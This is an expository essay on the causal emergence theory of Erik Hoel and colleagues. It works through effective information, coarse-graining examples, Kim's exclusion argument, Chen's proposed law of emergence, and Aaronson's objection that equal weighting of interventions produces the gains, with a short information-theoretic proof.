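# Effective Information and Causal Emergence: Finding the Scale of an Agent's Causal Power

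## The question and the concepts it needs

Causal emergence is a theory about the scale at which causes act. Almost anything complicated has several true descriptions. When a woman gets up to turn on a light, a physicist could describe atoms moving, a physiologist could describe neurons firing and muscles contracting, and a friend could say that she wanted to read. When a company closes a factory, we can list what each manager and clerk did, or say that the company closed it. People usually choose the description that suits their purpose. The theory concerns whether the causing happens at one of these scales and not at another, and whether we could identify that scale by measurement.

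Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013. Effective information, their measure, expresses in bits how strongly a system's present state determines its next one. In some small model systems, they found that it was higher for a coarse description than for the detailed one underneath. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Hoel called causal emergence a way of claiming "that your agent description is really real". Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, told the magazine that he could find little in an essay by Hoel that even the most orthodox reductionist would reject, since reductionists also use higher-level descriptions to make predictions. Hoel replied that he could prove that the higher scales have more causal influence, which reductionists deny.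 The two could agree on every value of effective information and still disagree about that claim, so it matters what goes into calculating those values.

### States, transitions and groupings

A switch can be up or down and a bulb can be lit or dark, so together they have four possible microstates, which are the states in the most detailed description available. In this example, the switch stays where it is and the bulb follows it a moment later. A transition matrix is a table giving the probability of each next state for each present state. The matrix for this circuit is shown below.

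| Present state | Next: up, lit | Next: up, dark | Next: down, lit | Next: down, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| up, dark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| down, lit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| down, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A loose contact would replace some of the ones and zeros with fractions. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) treats such a table as what all causal models have in common, whether they are presented as logic gates, a network of arrows or a list of transitions.

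A coarse-graining is a rule that assigns every microstate to a macrostate, a group of microstates that counts as one state. Grouping by the position of the switch gives two macrostates, "up" and "down", each of which leads to itself with probability 1. The smaller table leaves out whether the bulb is lit now, which has no effect on what happens next. If we group by the bulb instead, "lit" and "dark" each contain one microstate that leads to light and another that leads to darkness. With equal weight on each microstate, every entry in the two-by-two table is 1/2, so a perfectly reliable circuit looks random. There are 15 ways to divide four states into groups and 4,140 ways to divide eight. Hoel (2025) points out in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that most of a system's possible scales are poor descriptions of how it works.

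### Seeing and doing

The probabilities in a causal model have to come from interventions, because just watching a system can mislead. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator as a notation for interventions. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) starts with an equation for each observed variable and a probability distribution over the unobserved influences. The action do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

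Their example is a garden sprinkler. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. If nobody interferes, the probability of any full combination of these facts is a product of five factors:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar means "given". When someone turns the sprinkler on by hand, the factor P(sprinkler | season) drops out, and "sprinkler" takes the value "on" in the factor for the wet pavement. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but the person who just turned it on can infer neither from its running.

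The gap between seeing and doing can be large. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this for a minimal case, in which two variables both copy a hidden third. In the circuit, the two variables could be a pilot lamp on the wall and a bulb on the ceiling, both lit exactly when the mains power is on. The power is on with probability p. Someone who sees the pilot lamp lit can be certain that the bulb is lit too. But lighting the pilot lamp from a battery reveals nothing about the mains, so the probability that the bulb is lit stays at p.

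Intervening on a macrostate also requires deciding which of its several microstates to put the system in. Hoel defines the macro intervention as an average over micro interventions. Setting the circuit to "up" means starting half the trials from "up, lit" and half from "up, dark". The intervention distribution is the set of probabilities with which an experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states. Hoel gives every state in a given description the same probability, and compares this to random assignment in a clinical trial. Critics of the theory have focused on this choice of equal probabilities.

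### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

where Σ means a sum over all the values. A fair coin has two values with probability 1/2 each, and log₂ 2 is 1, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Suppose a coin toss sets the switch, and faulty wiring makes the bulb do the opposite of what it should one time in ten. The bulb is then lit half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the position of the switch reduces this uncertainty to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the wiring were sound and 0 if the wire were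 cut.

Effective information depends on the number of alternatives as well as on reliability. Hoel compares the ordinary switch with a dial that has 256 positions and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. Both work perfectly, but the dial and its bulb share more information, 8 bits, because the dial has more positions. This matters when comparing a coarse description with a fine one, because coarse-graining always reduces the number of states.

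Mutual information alone also does not measure causation. If the mains power is on half the time, the pilot lamp and the ceiling bulb have one bit of mutual information, though neither affects the other. The mutual information falls to zero when we intervene on the pilot lamp. Hoel and his colleagues therefore calculate mutual information between interventions and their effects, rather than from records of a system's ordinary behavior.

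### Sufficiency and necessity

A single number for causal strength runs together two different properties. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, write them as

suff(e, c) = P(e | c)

nec(e, c) = 1 − P(e | C∖c)

Here c is the cause, e the effect, C the set of candidate causes, and C∖c that set without c. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. In the faulty circuit, the "up" position has a sufficiency of 0.9 for light and a necessity of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The two values often differ. For example, buying a ticket has a necessity of 1 for winning a lottery but a sufficiency close to 0.

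Comolatti and Hoel reviewed more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found that they combine sufficiency and necessity or close relatives of them. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for instance, measured a cause by how much it raises the probability of its effect. This equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, which is 0.8 in the faulty circuit.

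When a cause has several alternatives, its necessity depends on how much weight each alternative gets, but its sufficiency does not. If the switch also has a middle position in which the bulb lights half the time, the sufficiency of "up" remains 0.9. If "middle" and "down" get equal weight, the probability of light without "up" is 0.3, and the necessity of "up" is 0.7. If "middle" gets only a tenth of the weight, that probability falls to 0.14 and the necessity rises to 0.86, even though the wiring is the same. Comolatti and Hoel accept this point and say that anyone who applies a measure of causation must first specify a distribution over the causes.

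### How macro facts depend on micro facts

Everyone in this debate accepts that the micro facts fix the macro facts, a relation philosophers call supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the microphysical details, but its price may differ.

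Coarse-graining guarantees supervenience because it assigns each microstate to exactly one macrostate. But supervenience is a weak relation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a pattern in which properties vary together, and reports an old worry that such a pattern may only be a sign that one thing determines another. Supervenience also does not amount to reduction, if reduction means that macro and micro properties are identical.

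A macrostate does not determine its microstate, because different microstates can make up the same macrostate. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that, because of multiple realizability, a mental kind such as pain cannot be identical with any one physical kind.

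The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells a case from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that shows what a purely physical account might miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next key will be 1. A physiologist could trace the nerve signals and muscle contractions in this one pedestrian. But there are unlimited physical ways to see a crash, remember a number and press a key, and only a description that mentions beliefs and intentions captures what they have in common.

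Reductionists can answer part of this well with the example of temperature, which is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas and something different in a solid or a plasma. Physicists still treat it as a textbook case of successful reduction, carried out separately for each kind of matter, so multiple realizability alone does not establish that macrostates have causal powers of their own.

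### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level properties cannot have causal powers unless they reduce to lower-level ones. In *Emergence* (2006), he aims the argument at emergentists, who hold that some higher-level properties are irreducible and bring new causal powers into the world. Let M be a mental state, say wanting to read, and M* a later one, the decision to get up. M depends on the brain state P, and M* on the brain state P*.

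1. Suppose that M causes M*.
2. Given P*, M* must occur, whatever happened earlier. So M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*. People relieve pain with ibuprofen on the same principle, by getting rid of the neural state underneath.
3. M has a base of its own, P. P is sufficient for M, and M is supposed to be sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*.
4. P does not cause M in the way that one event causes a later one, so M is no intermediate link in a chain from P to P*.
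5. P therefore already accounts for P*, and M has nothing left to do. The alternative is that every such effect has two sufficient causes, which Kim finds highly implausible.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* observes, the argument threatens every property that different physical states can realize, including those of biology and geology. By the same reasoning, a firm's decisions would add nothing to what its employees do. Some philosophers take this breadth as a sign that a premise must be false. Others identify each mental state with its physical realizer, which leaves only one cause, so there is no competition. On a third view, the powers of M are a subset of the powers of P, and the two compete no more than Gus and his foot do when Gus steps on someone's toe.

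In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), Kim himself leaves room for a modest kind of macro causation. He suggests that one could treat levels as levels of description, so that a single cause has both a higher-level and a lower-level description. Coarse-graining fits that suggestion well. To claim more for causal emergence, one would have to show that a macro description captures some causal fact that the micro description lacks.

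Hoel tries to do so with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact arrangement of the air molecules in the room is sufficient for the reading but not necessary, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same one. The temperature of the room is necessary. Kim's third step relies on sufficiency, but he adds that the argument works equally well if a cause is a condition without which the effect would not have happened. That seems right for P*, the exact physical state that follows, because a slightly different arrangement of molecules would have led to a slightly different state, but wrong for the reading, which would have stayed the same. So whether the argument still works depends on whether the effect is micro or macro. A reductionist can grant all this and still hold that the molecules do all the causing and that temperature summarizes them. The thermostat example strongly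 supports the claim that macrostates are often the better answer to "what caused that reading?", but gives much weaker support to the claim that they exert any influence of their own.

### Grain, boundary and goals

Calling something an agent means more than saying it has causes at a high level. It helps to distinguish the scale at which a system is best described causally, the boundary between it and its surroundings, and whether it has goals.

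Grain is the level at which a system is described, such as molecules or temperature, employees or the firm. Comparing grains requires first setting the system's boundary, that is, deciding which molecules or employees belong to it. A thermostat's boundary could contain the device alone, the device and its heater, or both together with the room. A firm has contractors, subsidiaries and agency staff, and its transition matrix can be drawn up with or without them. Albantakis told Quanta Magazine that a measure of causation should also settle the boundary, by identifying which groups of elements in the universe make up entities. Evidence about grain does not establish this further claim.

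Having a goal is different from having a best grain or a clear boundary. The psychologist William James, whom Hoel quotes, compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Both move straight towards what attracts them, but if a wall is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it while Romeo finds a way over or around. Romeo's ability to reach the same end by another route distinguishes him from the filings, and high scores for sufficiency and necessity at some scale are no evidence of that ability. Hoel suggests that effective information may peak at the natural scales of rocks, tsunamis and planets, so a rock could have a best grain and a clear boundary without having a goal.

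## The view that one scale has the most causal power

Effective information began as a measure of how strongly one part of a brain affects another. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced it in 2003, in *Measuring information integration*. They divided a set of connected elements into two parts, A and B, replaced the signals leaving A with random noise, and measured how varied the resulting states of B were. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, wrote the measure as

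EI(A→B) = I(A at maximum entropy; B)

"Maximum entropy" means that all of A's possible outputs are equally likely. Since noise has replaced A's own activity, B cannot influence A, so any information the two share must come from A's effects on B. The value is low if B barely responds to A or responds in the same way whatever A does.

Tononi already expected information integration, which he calculated from effective information, to be higher when the elements were minicolumns than when they were single neurons or whole brain areas. A minicolumn is a small group of neurons that share inputs and outputs. It may have a large effect on the rest of the brain when its neurons fire together, while single neurons firing at different times may have little effect.

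Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi developed this idea into a general theory of scale in a 2013 paper that forms the first chapter of Hoel's dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). They related a whole system at one moment to the same system at the next, rather than one part of a system to another, and repeated the calculation for different descriptions of the system.

### Determinism, degeneracy and size

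To find the effective information (EI) of a system with n states, an experimenter sets it into each state equally often and records what follows. Each row of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state after one of these interventions. The average of the rows gives the probabilities of the next state over the whole experiment. Then

EI = H(average row) − average of H(row)

H(average row) is the uncertainty about the next state when the intervention is unknown, and the average of H(row) is the uncertainty that remains once the intervention is known.

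With a reliable switch, the bulb is lit in half the trials and dark in the other half, so H(average row) is 1 bit. Each row has an entropy of 0, so EI is also 1 bit. If the bulb instead fails to light 20% of the time when the switch is up, but always stays dark when the switch is down, it is lit in 40% of the trials and H(average row) is 0.97 bits. The row for "up" has an entropy of 0.72 bits and the row for "down" has an entropy of 0, so their average is 0.36 bits and EI is 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits.

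The highest possible EI is log₂ n. A system reaches it only if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. EI falls below this maximum for two reasons, noise and convergence, and the theory measures each on a scale from 0 to 1:

determinism = 1 − (average of H(row)) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ n

effectiveness = determinism − degeneracy

EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

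The unreliable bulb has a determinism of 0.64 and a degeneracy of 0.03, so nearly all of its loss of effectiveness comes from noise. The 256-position dial and the reliable switch both have an effectiveness of 1, so the difference between the dial's 8 bits of EI and the switch's 1 bit comes entirely from log₂ n.

Hoel gives every state the same weight because how often people use a switch doesn't affect how well it controls the bulb. The main objection to the theory, discussed in the next section, is that weighting states equally at one scale means weighting them unequally at another.

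The four-state circuit of switch and bulb shows the trade-off between effectiveness and the number of states. Each state has only one possible next state, so determinism is 1. Only two of the four states are ever reached, so H(average row) is 1 bit out of a possible 2, and degeneracy is 0.5. Effectiveness is therefore 0.5, and EI is 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit. Grouping the states by the position of the switch removes the degeneracy and raises effectiveness to 1, but it halves log₂ n, so EI is still 1 bit. Grouping them by the bulb reduces EI to 0. A coarse description has higher EI only if it raises effectiveness by a larger factor than it reduces log₂ n.

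### A system of eight states

In Hoel's simplest deterministic case of causal emergence, three of four states lead to the same next state and the fourth leads to itself. The effect is larger with eight states, where states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself.

The next state is state 1 in seven trials out of eight and state 8 in the remaining one, so

H(average row) = 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.169 + 0.375 = 0.544 bits

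Every row is certain and has an entropy of 0. EI is therefore 0.54 bits, out of a possible 3. If we group states 1 to 7 into macrostate A and leave state 8 as macrostate B, A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The two-by-two table is the same as that of a reliable switch, and EI is 1 bit. Determinism is 1 both before and after the grouping, so the whole gain of 0.46 bits comes from degeneracy falling from 0.82 to 0.

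In Hoel's noisy version, each of states 1 to 7 leads to any one of those seven with probability 1/7, and state 8 again leads to itself. All eight states are equally likely as next states, so H(average row) is 3 bits and degeneracy is 0. Seven of the eight rows have an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and the average over all eight is 2.46 bits. EI is again 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55). The same grouping yields the same two-by-two table and the same EI of 1 bit, but here all of the gain comes from determinism.

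| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | log₂ n | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent system, 8 states | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Noisy system, 8 states | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Either system, 2 macrostates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi divide any such change in EI into an effectiveness part and a size part. In both systems, higher effectiveness adds 0.82 bits and the smaller number of states subtracts 0.36 bits. The size part is always negative for a coarse description. They think this disadvantage is why reduction has been such a good default strategy in science.

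Grouping states can raise EI even when those states behave differently. Hoel gives another eight-state system in which each of the first seven states has its own pattern of transitions among the seven. The system's EI is 0.81 bits, and the same grouping raises it to 1 bit. The gap can be much wider. With a thousand states, 999 of which lead at random to one another, EI is about 0.01 bits for the detailed description and 1 bit for the two-state description.

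EI is the average, over interventions, of each state's "effect information", which measures how far the state's row differs from the average row. In both eight-state systems, state 8 has 3 bits of effect information and each of the other seven has 0.19. After the grouping, A (states 1 to 7) and B (state 8) have 1 bit each. State 8 behaves as it did before, but its effect information drops from 3 bits to 1. The average still rises because states 1 to 7 now share a value of 1 bit and state 8 accounts for half of the interventions instead of an eighth.

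### Searching for the best description

In this theory, a computer program searches for the scale of a system's causal power. It lists the permitted groupings of microstates, computes a transition matrix for each grouping by averaging over the microstates in every group, and calculates EI. The grouping with the highest EI is the system's causal scale, and the amount by which its EI exceeds that of the detailed description is the degree of causal emergence. If no grouping has a higher EI than the detailed description, the result is called causal reduction.

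The result depends on which groupings are permitted. For networks of on–off elements, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi first assign the elements to macro elements and then group the states within each. They require each grouping to treat the elements within a macro element as interchangeable. Two elements may form a macro element that is "on" when both are on and "off" otherwise, but not one that is "on" whenever the first element is on, because that would carry micro information to the macro level. This rule excludes grouping the circuit by the position of its switch.

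The number of calculations grows very fast as elements are added. Two elements need 5, three need 27 and four need 180, so an exhaustive search is impossible for any real brain or organism. If a system's detailed EI is higher than log₂ of some number of macrostates, no description with that many macrostates can have a higher EI, so the search can skip them. There is also very little to gain from searching if the system's effectiveness is already close to 1.

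The six-gate network in the 2013 paper shows how a gain can arise in a system without noise. An AND gate comes on only if both of its inputs were on a moment earlier. The six gates form three pairs in a ring, and both gates of each pair take their inputs from the pair before. If both gates of one pair are on, both gates of the next pair come on. In the other three cases, both go off. Each pair therefore works like Hoel's four-state system and contributes 0.81 bits, so the network has 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. At the macro scale, each pair is treated as one element that is on when both gates are on. Each element copies the one before it, so all eight macrostates lead to different macrostates and EI is 3 bits.

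The paper's other examples include noisy gates, groupings over time, and one circuit for which the detailed description has the higher EI.

| Network | Detailed EI (bits) | Coarse EI (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates, grouped into two elements | 1.15 | 1.55 | +0.40 |
| Six reliable AND gates, grouped into three elements | 2.43 | 3.00 | +0.57 |
| Two burst-detecting elements, with two time steps grouped into one | 1.38 | 2.00 | +0.62 |
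| Nine neuron-like elements, grouped in threes over two time steps | 0.59 | 3.51 | +2.92 |
| Nine-gate circuit, treated as one exclusive-or gate with its inputs and output | 7.43 | 2.00 | −5.43 |

In the example of the four noisy gates, 91% of the gain in effectiveness comes from determinism, which rises from 0.34 to 0.78. A single gate's misfire matters less when only the state of its pair counts.

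The two burst-detecting elements illustrate grouping over time. Each element sends out two spikes in a row after it has received two in a row. One time step covers only half of a burst, and EI over one step is 0.16 bits. Over two steps it is 1.38 bits. If two successive spikes count as "on" and everything else as "off", the elements become perfectly reliable and EI reaches 2 bits.

The nine neuron-like elements show the largest gain, but the authors could not search every grouping because the system has 262,144 states over two time steps. They assumed from their smaller examples that the grouping they had chosen was the best. Their calculation still establishes causal emergence, which requires only one grouping with a higher EI, but another grouping might have an even higher EI.

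The nine-gate circuit is reliable and has little convergence, so a coarser description has almost no noise or convergence to remove. The paper adds that real digital gates consist of many noisy analog components, whose redundant arrangement cancels the noise. Relative to those components, the nine gates are themselves a macro description and might well have higher EI. Whether a level counts as emergent therefore depends on which level is chosen as the bottom.

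### Black boxes and omitted states

Averaging is a poor way to describe some things. A neuron receives signals at its dendrites, passes them through its cell body and sends them out along its axon, and the average state of these three parts is not what affects the next neuron. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018), William Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi developed black-boxing as an alternative to the usual practice, borrowed from statistical physics, of averaging over micro elements and time steps. A black box hides a component's inner workings, and its state is the state of its output. In an email to Quanta Magazine, Tononi called black-boxing "the truly general form of causal emergence".

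Hoel counts any description with fewer states than the full one as a macroscale. A modeler can hold an element at a fixed value as a background condition, let it vary without recording it, or leave some of the system's states out of the model. Each of these can raise EI. In one of his examples, six of eight states lead at random to any of the eight, while state 7 always leads to itself, as does state 8. EI is 0.63 bits for the model with all eight states and 1 bit for a model with only states 7 and 8.

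That gain differs from the one in the AND-gate network, where the grouped gates still cover every state that the network can be in. The two-state model doesn't cover a system that starts in one of the other six states, so its higher value comes from excluding cases. This is not good evidence that the larger system has its causal power at a higher scale, though engineers reasonably exclude cases when they model a circuit on the assumption that it has power.

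### Error-correcting codes

It may seem odd that a description with less detail can contain more information. Hoel's explanation draws on the work of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. A communication channel turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, and the table of these probabilities has the same form as a transition matrix. How much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the most that can get through with the best choice of input probabilities:

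C = max over p(X) of I(X; Y)

Hoel's example is a channel with four inputs and four outputs. Each of the first three inputs produces one of the first three outputs at random, and the fourth input always produces the fourth output. To send a message of twelve binary digits, a sender could let each input stand for two digits. This takes six uses of the channel, but only 0.81 bits get through per use, and the message arrives with many errors. If the sender instead uses any of the first three inputs for 0 and the fourth for 1, the message takes twelve uses and arrives without errors, at 1 bit per use, which is the channel's capacity.

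A macro description works like the second code, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI of any permitted description of it. For a network of eight elements, he estimated the channel capacity by searching numerically from millions of random input distributions. As he allowed more kinds of macro description (groupings, black boxes and fixed background conditions), the best EI got closer to the channel capacity.

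The comparison also explains why some systems show no causal emergence. If every row of a matrix contains the same probabilities in a different order, and all the columns have the same sum, then equal input probabilities are already the best choice, so no coarse description can improve on the detailed one.

Channel capacity, however, is a property of the full micro table. Shannon's maximum covers every way of weighting the micro inputs, including the one that uses the fourth input half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. As Hoel notes, causal capacity can therefore never exceed channel capacity. A macro description can contain more information than the micro table does with equal weights, but never more than the micro table does with the best weights. The analogy makes the numbers much easier to understand, but it gives no independent reason to think that the macro level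 has a power that the micro level lacks.

### Is there always a peak in the middle?

The examples so far show that a coarse description can have higher EI than a detailed one, at least in small systems. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, argues more generally that causal power peaks at an intermediate scale in a broad class of systems whose parts interact only with their neighbors.

Chen divides a lattice into blocks of width ℓ, sets the average value of each block by intervention, and measures the mutual information between that average and the block's average one time step later. Two effects pull in opposite directions. Larger blocks average out more noise. But influences travel only a limited distance in one time step, so Chen assumes that larger blocks respond more weakly. If s is the strength of the response, d the number of dimensions and C a constant, the argument gives a lower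 bound:

EI ≥ ½ log₂(1 + C s² ℓᵈ)

If s eventually falls fast enough as ℓ grows, this bound first rises and then declines, with a maximum in between.

Chen proves less than the law stated in the paper's title. The proof finds a maximum in a lower bound on EI, but EI itself could keep rising while that bound falls. The assumption about s is also doubtful. Chen's own example is diffusion, for which the paper gives s ≈ 1 − c/ℓ², where c is a constant. This value approaches 1 as the blocks get larger, because a large block loses relatively little across its edges. With that value of s, the bound rises without limit, so it has no maximum.

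The rest of the evidence comes from two simulations, each on a grid of 64 by 64 sites. One is the Ising model of magnetism, in which each site points up or down and tends to align with its neighbors, while heat disturbs the alignment. EI was 0.03 bits for single sites, rose to 1.46 bits for blocks 16 sites wide, and fell to 1.08 bits for blocks 32 wide. Chen also found peaks at smaller block sizes at two other temperatures. The other simulation has 400 agents that lay and follow chemical trails, as ants do. EI peaked at 0.86 bits for blocks 8 wide, compared with about 0.75 bits for blocks half and twice as wide. This is weak support for a peak, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05 bits, which makes the difference only about one and a half times its own standard error.

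The fall in the Ising model is well outside the margin of error, but Chen's explanation for it does not fit the procedure. Every block on the grid receives the same target at the same time, so no block has surroundings that pull it towards a different value, and it is hard to see how slow propagation could weaken the response. Chen also uses three target values at every scale. Coarse descriptions therefore avoid the loss of states that counts against them in Hoel's formula, so the two kinds of EI are not directly comparable. Chen suggests that the law may apply to cortical columns, to neighborhoods as targets of social policy and to modules inside large language models. The simulations cover none of these systems and measure effects only one time step ahead. For now, whether a peak exists has to be established case by case.

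### Turning the exclusion argument around

Kim's exclusion argument was that macro causes add nothing to a complete set of micro causes. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept that macro facts supervene on micro facts, and that causation in a given system at a given time happens at only one level, since otherwise we would count the same causes twice. But they locate causation at the level where EI is highest, which need not be the micro level. If it is a macro level, the macro causes exclude the micro causes, and they say that the macro level "supersedes" the micro.

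The network of six AND gates is a good test of this reversal. The state of the gates fixes their next state, and therefore the next state of the three pairs, so Kim's premise that the micro state is sufficient for what follows is true here. The grouped description has a higher EI only because it ignores differences among the gates that have no effect on what comes next. A reductionist can accept that EI is 2.43 bits for the gates and 3 bits for the pairs, and still hold that the gates cause everything that happens in the network.

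Noise gives the argument only limited support. In the noisy eight-state system, nobody can predict which state will follow state 3. But state 3 is certain to lead to some member of the group A, so it is sufficient for the macro effect, just as A is. It is not necessary, because six other states would have had the same macro effect. The exact arrangement of the molecules in the thermostat example was likewise not necessary for its effect. The reversal therefore needs a premise that the calculations do not supply, namely that the level with the highest EI is the one that does the causing.

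One reason to take EI seriously is that other measures of causation show the same gain. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) found causal emergence under every one of more than a dozen measures, with EI the most conservative. But these measures all draw on sufficiency and necessity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be. The agreement also does not answer the reductionist's reply, which is compatible with macro causes scoring higher.

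Physicists sometimes raise a different objection, according to Quanta Magazine. They hold that noise is only a name for what a model leaves out, and that someone who knew the exact state of the universe could predict everything that follows. Hoel agrees that if every microstate led to its own unique next state, effectiveness would be 1 at the micro level and causal emergence would be impossible, but he considers it an open question whether physics works that way. He adds that real systems are exposed to outside noise, and that scientists have to start from the lowest level they can observe or manipulate. Albantakis answers that a prediction for the universe as a whole would not identify any of the things in it.

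Hoel's reply defends the theory's practical use well, since a neuroscientist who has to choose between recording single neurons and recording groups of them faces real noise, wherever it comes from. It is a much weaker defense of the claim that macro causes exclude micro causes. If the noise comes from outside the system, we could widen the system's boundary to include the sources of the noise, and the macro description might lose its advantage. Whether a person's decisions supersede the atoms would then depend on how much of the surroundings we had included.

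### The scale of an agent

Hoel applies this reversal to people when he claims that causal emergence makes an agent description "really real". He told Quanta Magazine that if someone says their atoms made them do something, that might be "provably not true". His example is predicting where you will be in twelve hours. A list of your atoms and their positions would be almost useless because so much noise would intervene. But if it is now midday, someone with a description of your habits and physiology can tell at once that you will be asleep.

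The illustration makes it plausible that EI is higher for a psychological description than for an atomic one, but doesn't prove it. Nobody has a transition matrix for a person's atoms or for their beliefs and desires, and the existing proofs concern systems like the AND gates. The example is also about prediction, and a reductionist can accept that psychology predicts people better than lists of atoms do.

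Even if EI peaks above the level of atoms, it may not peak at the level of the agent. Tononi and his colleagues hypothesize that the scale of peak causation in the brain corresponds to the scale of conscious decisions. Albantakis has guessed from brain imaging that this might be the scale of microcolumns, which contain around 100 neurons. But a person's wish to read is not a state of one microcolumn, and a description of a whole brain in terms of its microcolumns is far from a description in terms of beliefs and desires. If causation happens only at the level of microcolumns, then neither the person's reasons nor the atoms cause anything. Defending the agent description would require either showing that EI is highest at the agent's level or giving up the claim that causation happens at only one level. Hoel has since called this version of the theory incomplete, and his revised version allows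 causal power to be spread across several scales.

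## The objection that the gain comes from the choice of interventions

Effective information gives every state in a description the same weight, so changing the description also changes how often the system is put into each state. In the convergent eight-state system, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. At the micro scale, Hoel's rule puts the system into state 8 in one trial out of eight. At the macro scale, state 8 is the only member of macrostate B, so the same rule puts the system there in half of the trials. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), Aaronson argued that this difference accounts for the whole gain in EI, which he called a "normalization trick". The micro value measures how informative the present state is when state 8 is rare, and the macro value measures how informative it is when state 8 is common.

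### Running the same experiment at both scales

Suppose that an experimenter puts the system into state 8 with probability q and into one of the other seven states the rest of the time. The next state is then state 8 with probability q and state 1 with probability 1 − q. Every row of the transition matrix is certain, so the mutual information between present and next state is simply the entropy of the next state:

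q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

The macro description gives the same formula, because B follows with probability q and A with probability 1 − q. The experimenter's choice among the first seven states makes no difference, since they all have the same effect.

| Probability of state 8 | Micro information (bits) | Macro information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
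| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel's comparison sets the micro value for 1/8 against the macro value for 1/2.

The network of six AND gates behaves in the same way. Each pair of gates has one microstate that counts as "on" and three that count as "off". Each pair is therefore on in a quarter of the trials if the microstates are weighted equally, and in half if the macrostates are weighted equally. This difference accounts for the rise in EI from 2.43 bits to 3. But someone who sets the individual gates can also turn each pair on in half of the trials, and the EI of the micro description is then 3 bits too.

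In the comments under his post, Aaronson put the objection more strongly. He thought there were two sensible ways to compare scales: start from a natural distribution over the microstates and group it to get the distribution over the macrostates, or let the experimenter choose the most informative interventions. Either way, the micro description does at least as well as the macro one. Hoel's comparison gives the macro experimenter a favorable distribution but holds the micro experimenter to equal weights, and Aaronson saw no reason to treat them differently.

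### Two proofs

Aaronson's argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let X be the present microstate and Y the next one. Let U be the macrostate that contains X, and V the macrostate that contains Y. Whatever probabilities the experimenter gives to the values of X, the theorem implies that

I(U; V) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof needs only the fact that extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average.

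1. Anyone who knows Y also knows V, so H(X | Y) ≤ H(X | V). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives I(X; V) ≤ I(X; Y).
2. Anyone who knows X also knows U, so H(V | X) ≤ H(V | U). Subtracting both sides from H(V) gives I(U; V) ≤ I(X; V).
3. Therefore I(U; V) ≤ I(X; V) ≤ I(X; Y).

Coarse-graining cannot raise EI if each of the k macrostates contains the same number of microstates, m.

1. Micro EI is I(X; Y) when every microstate has probability 1/(km).
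2. Each macrostate then has a total probability of m × 1/(km) = 1/k. These are the equal weights that macro EI requires.
3. Within a macrostate, every microstate is equally likely. This matches Hoel's definition of a macro intervention as an average over micro interventions.
4. So I(U; V) is macro EI, and by the inequality it cannot exceed micro EI.

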